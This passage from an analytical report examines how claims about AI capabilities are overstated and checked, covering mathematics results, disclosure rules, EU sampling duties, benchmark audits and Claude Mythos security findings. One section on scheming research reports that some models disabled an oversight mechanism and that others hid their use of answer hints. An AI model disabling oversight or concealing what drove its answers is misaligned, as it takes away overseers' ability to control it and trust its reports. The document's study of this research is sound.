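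The October figures are more informative. The results covered 372 of about 4,000 problems tried, or 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems tried, and special cases of another 27%. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, about 42% of the results, or 4% of the problems tried, had complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Even so, any one of the better results would have been a notable success for a human mathematician.

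A success rate also depends on the list of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both could be accurate if the earlier problems were easier or better suited to the model. DeepMind's 353 problems likewise included only Erdős problems that someone had already written in formal logic.

Reported computing times and costs are easy to misread for the same reason. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average October result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If the failed attempts used as much, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each result it could publish. In May, DeepMind reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each of the 353 problems, each of the nine solutions cost nearly $12,000. Someone budgeting to solve one particular problem also has to account for the likelihood of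 failure.

Outside testers can fix the list of problems and the number of attempts in advance. Epoch AI gives each major new model four attempts at every problem in a collection of unsolved problems and records which it solves. According to Understanding AI, AI systems had solved three of 50 soon after the August release, mostly less interesting ones. Models have improved since, but the method would still distinguish a system that regularly solves open problems from one that solved a few after a long search.

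### Human guidance and earlier work

Human help can be as small as a choice of prompt. Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when he told it that nobody knew the answer, so he and Price learned to make problems sound easier than they were. In August OpenAI said its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs, but its system had generated the mathematical arguments. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent.

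The zeta function result was an exception. OpenAI said that it did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computing. A reader who assumed that this result, the most famous one, took the average amount of computing would therefore probably underestimate it.

A week before the October release, nine leading scholars advised laboratories on what to disclose. OpenAI had first approached some of them about an advisory board, but they formed an independent, unpaid group instead. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked laboratories to disclose the prompts, time taken and estimated cost for every result, how they had chosen their problems, and how many problems of comparable difficulty their models had failed to solve. OpenAI published the number of problems attempted and the average computing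 time, but it gave prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

Credit for earlier work matters here because readers need to know what a correct proof drew on to judge the system's ability. Richard Schwartz had solved a problem about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost fifty years, and he set a variation on it for First Proof's second round. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the new version fairly quickly, while someone who did not might need years. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his argument. Two of those did not cite his paper, and one followed parts of it line by line, down to the labels. The correct proofs showed skill in adapting a known method, but not the originality that the problem would have required without it.

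AGMAI therefore asked laboratories to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if a model had found those ideas independently. With the October release, OpenAI committed to improving the citations in future releases. Without citations, only a reader who already knows the literature can tell how much of a correct proof is new.

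## Which disclosure rules and testing practices worked

The mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 were easiest to judge when a developer reported how many problems its system had tried. Reporting that number would not have corrected every earlier overclaim, because demonstrations overstated what systems could do for different reasons.

| Case | Who chose the inputs | What the developer disclosed, and where | Who found the gap | Time to correction | What could have exposed it sooner |
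|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM, 1954 | Georgetown's linguists | 250 words and six rules, in the press | A government committee | 12 years | New sentences from outsiders |
| SHRDLU, 1970 | Winograd | Many limits, in his publications | Winograd, in an interview | About 20 years | A count of outsiders' sentences it handled |
| AM, 1976 | Lenat | "Perhaps the best overall run", in his thesis | Ritchie and Hanna | 8 years | Results of every run |
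| Tesla's video, 2016 | Tesla | Nothing about the mapped route or failed takes | Reporters, then an engineer under oath | 5–6 years | The number of takes |
| Microsoft's translations, 2018 | Contest organisers, though Microsoft chose the judges | All the translations, online | Two university groups | 5 months | Whole articles and professional judges |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Tries per sample, in the captions | OpenAI | None needed | A typical sample beside each chosen one |
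| Gemini video, 2023 | Google | Shortening, in the film; prompts, in a linked post | A Bloomberg columnist | About a day | An on-screen note about still frames and typed prompts |
| Devin's video, 2024 | Cognition | A benchmark score, in the launch post | A programmer on YouTube | About a month | The client's full request and a list of jobs tried |
| o3 on FrontierMath, 2024 | Epoch AI's mathematicians | OpenAI's support, in a line of Epoch's paper | A contractor, then Epoch's own test | 1 month for the access, 4 for the lower score | A run by Epoch on problems OpenAI had not seen |
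| Llama 4 on Arena, 2025 | Arena's users, though Meta chose the variant | "Experimental chat version", in the launch text | Testers, Arena and outside researchers | Weeks | A rating for the released model only |
| Ten Erdős problems, 2025 | OpenAI staff | "Listed as open", in a researcher's post | The website's owner | Days | A question to the website's owner |
| Cursor's browser, 2026 | Cursor | The code, through a link | A programmer | 2 days | Working instructions for running it |

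Georgetown's linguists had fitted their program to the demonstration sentences, so a few new sentences could have made it fail. A count of attempts would only have made it look better. Lenat and OpenAI picked outputs from a larger set, so readers needed to know the size of the set and see some typical outputs. Google and Tesla edited their films, so viewers needed the original prompts or a list of takes to judge them properly. The test's records, a contractor's complaint and a second run revealed that Meta and OpenAI had advantages on a shared test.

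Critics worked fastest when the developer had published raw material, as Google, Cursor and Microsoft did. Tesla published none, and its video went largely unchallenged for about five years.

In the table, correction also appears to have become much faster since the 1970s. Some of this change is probably real, since far more people can now examine a claim. But the table cannot yet include an overclaim from 2025 that takes ten years to expose, so recent cases would look fast even if correction had not sped up. The two films are a fairer comparison because large companies released both in the age of social media, although one pair of cases is too few for a firm conclusion.

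Letting outsiders test a system on their own tasks would have helped in most of these cases, but it would not have shown who had seen FrontierMath's answers or that someone had already solved the Erdős problems.

### Model cards and checklists

A model card is a document that describes a model's intended uses, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers usually filled in the training section, but they were much less likely to complete the sections on evaluation and limitations, which readers most need to spot an overclaim. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, and downloads rose somewhat. Their study measured how fully developers completed the cards and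 whether downloads rose, but not whether developers' claims became more accurate.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. Its first question is whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. This addresses overclaiming directly, but authors assess their own work. The best-known evidence of an effect comes from an earlier NeurIPS programme, which combined a checklist with a policy encouraging authors to share code. The proportion of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to three quarters in 2019. Shared code makes overclaims easier to find, but the increase does not show that authors made fewer of them.

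Medical researchers have checklists for work on language models too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a review that checked 159 papers from leading medical journals against one of them. Almost 97% of the papers named the model's version, but only 49% gave the exact prompt and 15% explained how they had dealt with random variation in the answers. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a result came from one attempt or the best of several. The papers appeared before the checklist did, so these figures could serve as a baseline for measuring its effect.

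Company disclosure appears to have declined. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100, fell from 58 to 40 between two recent editions, as Gringras and Salahshoor also note. The index's questions changed between those editions, so some of the fall may reflect a stricter test.

Checklists also don't address much of the advertising in research papers. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that nobody holds machine learning researchers to account when the social benefits they promise fail to appear. Reviewers tend to accept a benchmark score as sufficient support for such promises. What the score measures may also be unclear. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.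 A developer can run a test of "reasoning" honestly, report every setting and still overclaim if the questions measure something narrower.

### The EU's random samples

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, deals with selected examples more directly. Under its safety chapter, a company must send a report to the EU's AI Office before placing one of the most advanced models on the market. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs". The company must also describe how it ran and scored the test, and supply more samples if the office asks.

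Five random samples will usually reveal a common fault. If half of an evaluation's transcripts have a scoring error, the chance that at least one of the five has an error is 97% (1 − 0.5^5). If one transcript in ten has an error, the chance is only 41%, and the office would need 29 samples to raise it to 95%. Five samples without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 45%. The company also draws the samples itself. The office could make cherry-picking harder by specifying which test items it wants to see.

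Readers of a launch announcement may not see any of these samples. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. The duty covers evaluations of large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, so it would not have applied to the Gemini film or Meta's Arena rating.

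The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety chapter's lead drafters expected its duties to apply to between five and fifteen companies.

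The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose large-scale risks. The requests went to more than 30 companies, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Among other things, the Commission asked what access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement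 Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*.

The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies supply the samples or whether anyone has found an overclaim in them. In November 2026 several campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check evaluation results. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

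### Papers that test old models

Researchers can also make AI look less capable than it is by testing an old or cheap model and drawing a conclusion about AI in general. To measure how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 papers and select 18,574 that reported tests of named models on practical tasks, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and science.

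The DeepSeek model also recorded whether each abstract's conclusion was about the models tested or about AI as a class. After correcting for classification errors, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that 52.5% of abstracts generalised to the whole class (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). Such conclusions became more common over the period. The researchers could not afford to have people read all the papers, so they compared the classifications with those of other language models on a sample of 150. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since the models may share a bias.

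Next they compared the models in the papers with the best public model at the time of each test, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave a test date, so they had to estimate most of the dates. Among 746 papers with a stated date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may also choose newer models, but the difference still makes the 10.45-point figure hard to rely on.

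Testing an old model is only one way to understate what AI can do. A researcher may also switch off a model's reasoning mode, withhold tools such as web search, or use a bare prompt. If nine such choices each reduce the model's performance by a tenth, and the losses are independent, the researcher will see only 39% of what it can do (0.9^9). Gringras and Salahshoor offer this figure as an illustration, since real losses overlap. They also describe an imaginary medical study that tests GPT-4o mini without tools and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and doctors who read the article have no reason to think a better model might succeed.

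Nobody repeated the papers' tests with better models, so the audit does not show that their conclusions are wrong. Not all of the 52.5% are understatements, since an author can also generalise from one model's success. The proposed remedy is a 13-item checklist covering details such as the model's exact version, the test date, the reasoning mode and the tools. It would guard against overstatement as well as understatement, because Llama 4's users would have known from the same details that they could not download the model with the high rating. The checklist dates only from 2026, so there has been little time to measure its effect.

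### Ape language and AI scheming

Safety researchers may also exaggerate how devious AI systems are. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute raise this concern about research on scheming, in which a system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

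A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Researchers collected impressive moments like this without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, in which he repeatedly asked for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

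Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that attributes human motives to models. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that many of the methods are too weak to support a strong claim about whether models can scheme.

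Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who build such demonstrations, had already defended them in a 2023 essay on "model organisms of misalignment". They argued for deliberately producing failures in the laboratory to study them before they arise in use. As in the dispute over GPT-3, one genuine example can refute a claim that a system will never do something. Rare failures also matter when many people use a system, since one that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will occur about a hundred times in a million.

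Safety testers also have reason to report the best of several attempts. As with propaganda written by GPT-2, the best attempt is a fair guide to the danger, because someone misusing the model can also try again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes weapons-related tests in which a model passes if any of five attempts succeeds.

The defence is sound for claims about what a model can do, but it does not establish how often a model would do it unprompted. Even a single example supports a claim only if the researchers have described it correctly. Nim did make signs, but they were not sentences, and a model told to pursue a goal at all costs may simply be following that instruction. A control condition helps to separate these explanations. In another study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers compared models'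 answers to questions with and without a hint about the right answer. Models often switched to the hinted answer, but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. The comparison provides a rate as well as an example, although it does not show that the models meant to deceive anyone.

Incidents outside the laboratory could provide better evidence about frequency. According to Uuk, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents had involved their models.

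### Claims about Claude Mythos

Most of these checks depend on outsiders being able to run the system or see its results. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. It gave access to selected companies and open-source groups through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because they had not yet been fixed. This was responsible, since attackers could have used the details, but it meant that readers could not check most of the findings behind the claim.

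Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. A sample of 198 is reasonable if the reviewers drew it at random, so readers needed to know how Anthropic had picked it. If the reviewers had confirmed 90% of the reports in a random sample of that size, for instance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 93%.

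In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned bugs in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time. The browser lacked some of its usual defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two bugs. Without those two, the rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic disclosed both figures, but some commentators repeated only the 72%.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer and computer scientist Newport thought early independent tests suggested that Mythos was an existing model tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. He proposed at first discounting AI companies' own claims almost entirely. In June, however, the US government confirmed that testers using Mythos had found flaws in secret government systems (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*).

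Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, gives these totals for early November:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
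| Marked as fixed | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the last figure as the main result. That figure is a poor measure of the model's accuracy, because a flaw is real even if no volunteer has repaired it yet. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's data and found only part of the criticism justified. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

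The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave a better reason for doubt when they rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are true positives. The figures may measure different things, since a report can describe a real bug that poses no security risk. Also, one project is not a random sample. VulnCheck also questioned how Anthropic had counted duplicates and withdrawn findings.

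VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's entries in the main public catalogue of security flaws, about 0.5% of the total, to Anthropic. Some may not have come from Mythos, but together with the government's confirmation, they fit Anthropic's account better than Newport's. Outsiders still cannot check the full number of severe flaws, because four fifths of the ledger's findings remain secret.

A developer can make later checking easier by publishing a cryptographic hash of each secret report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The hash proves that the report existed when the hash was published, but not that the flaw is real or that the developer counted its failures. To check those, someone independent has to test the model under a confidentiality agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one such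 arrangement, in which the UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says its systems do not store the content of outside evaluations, which helps keep the test questions out of later training data.

The EU Code is less useful for unreleased models. It requires a company to file its report before placing a model on the market, so a company may be able to announce results from a purely internal model without filing anything first.
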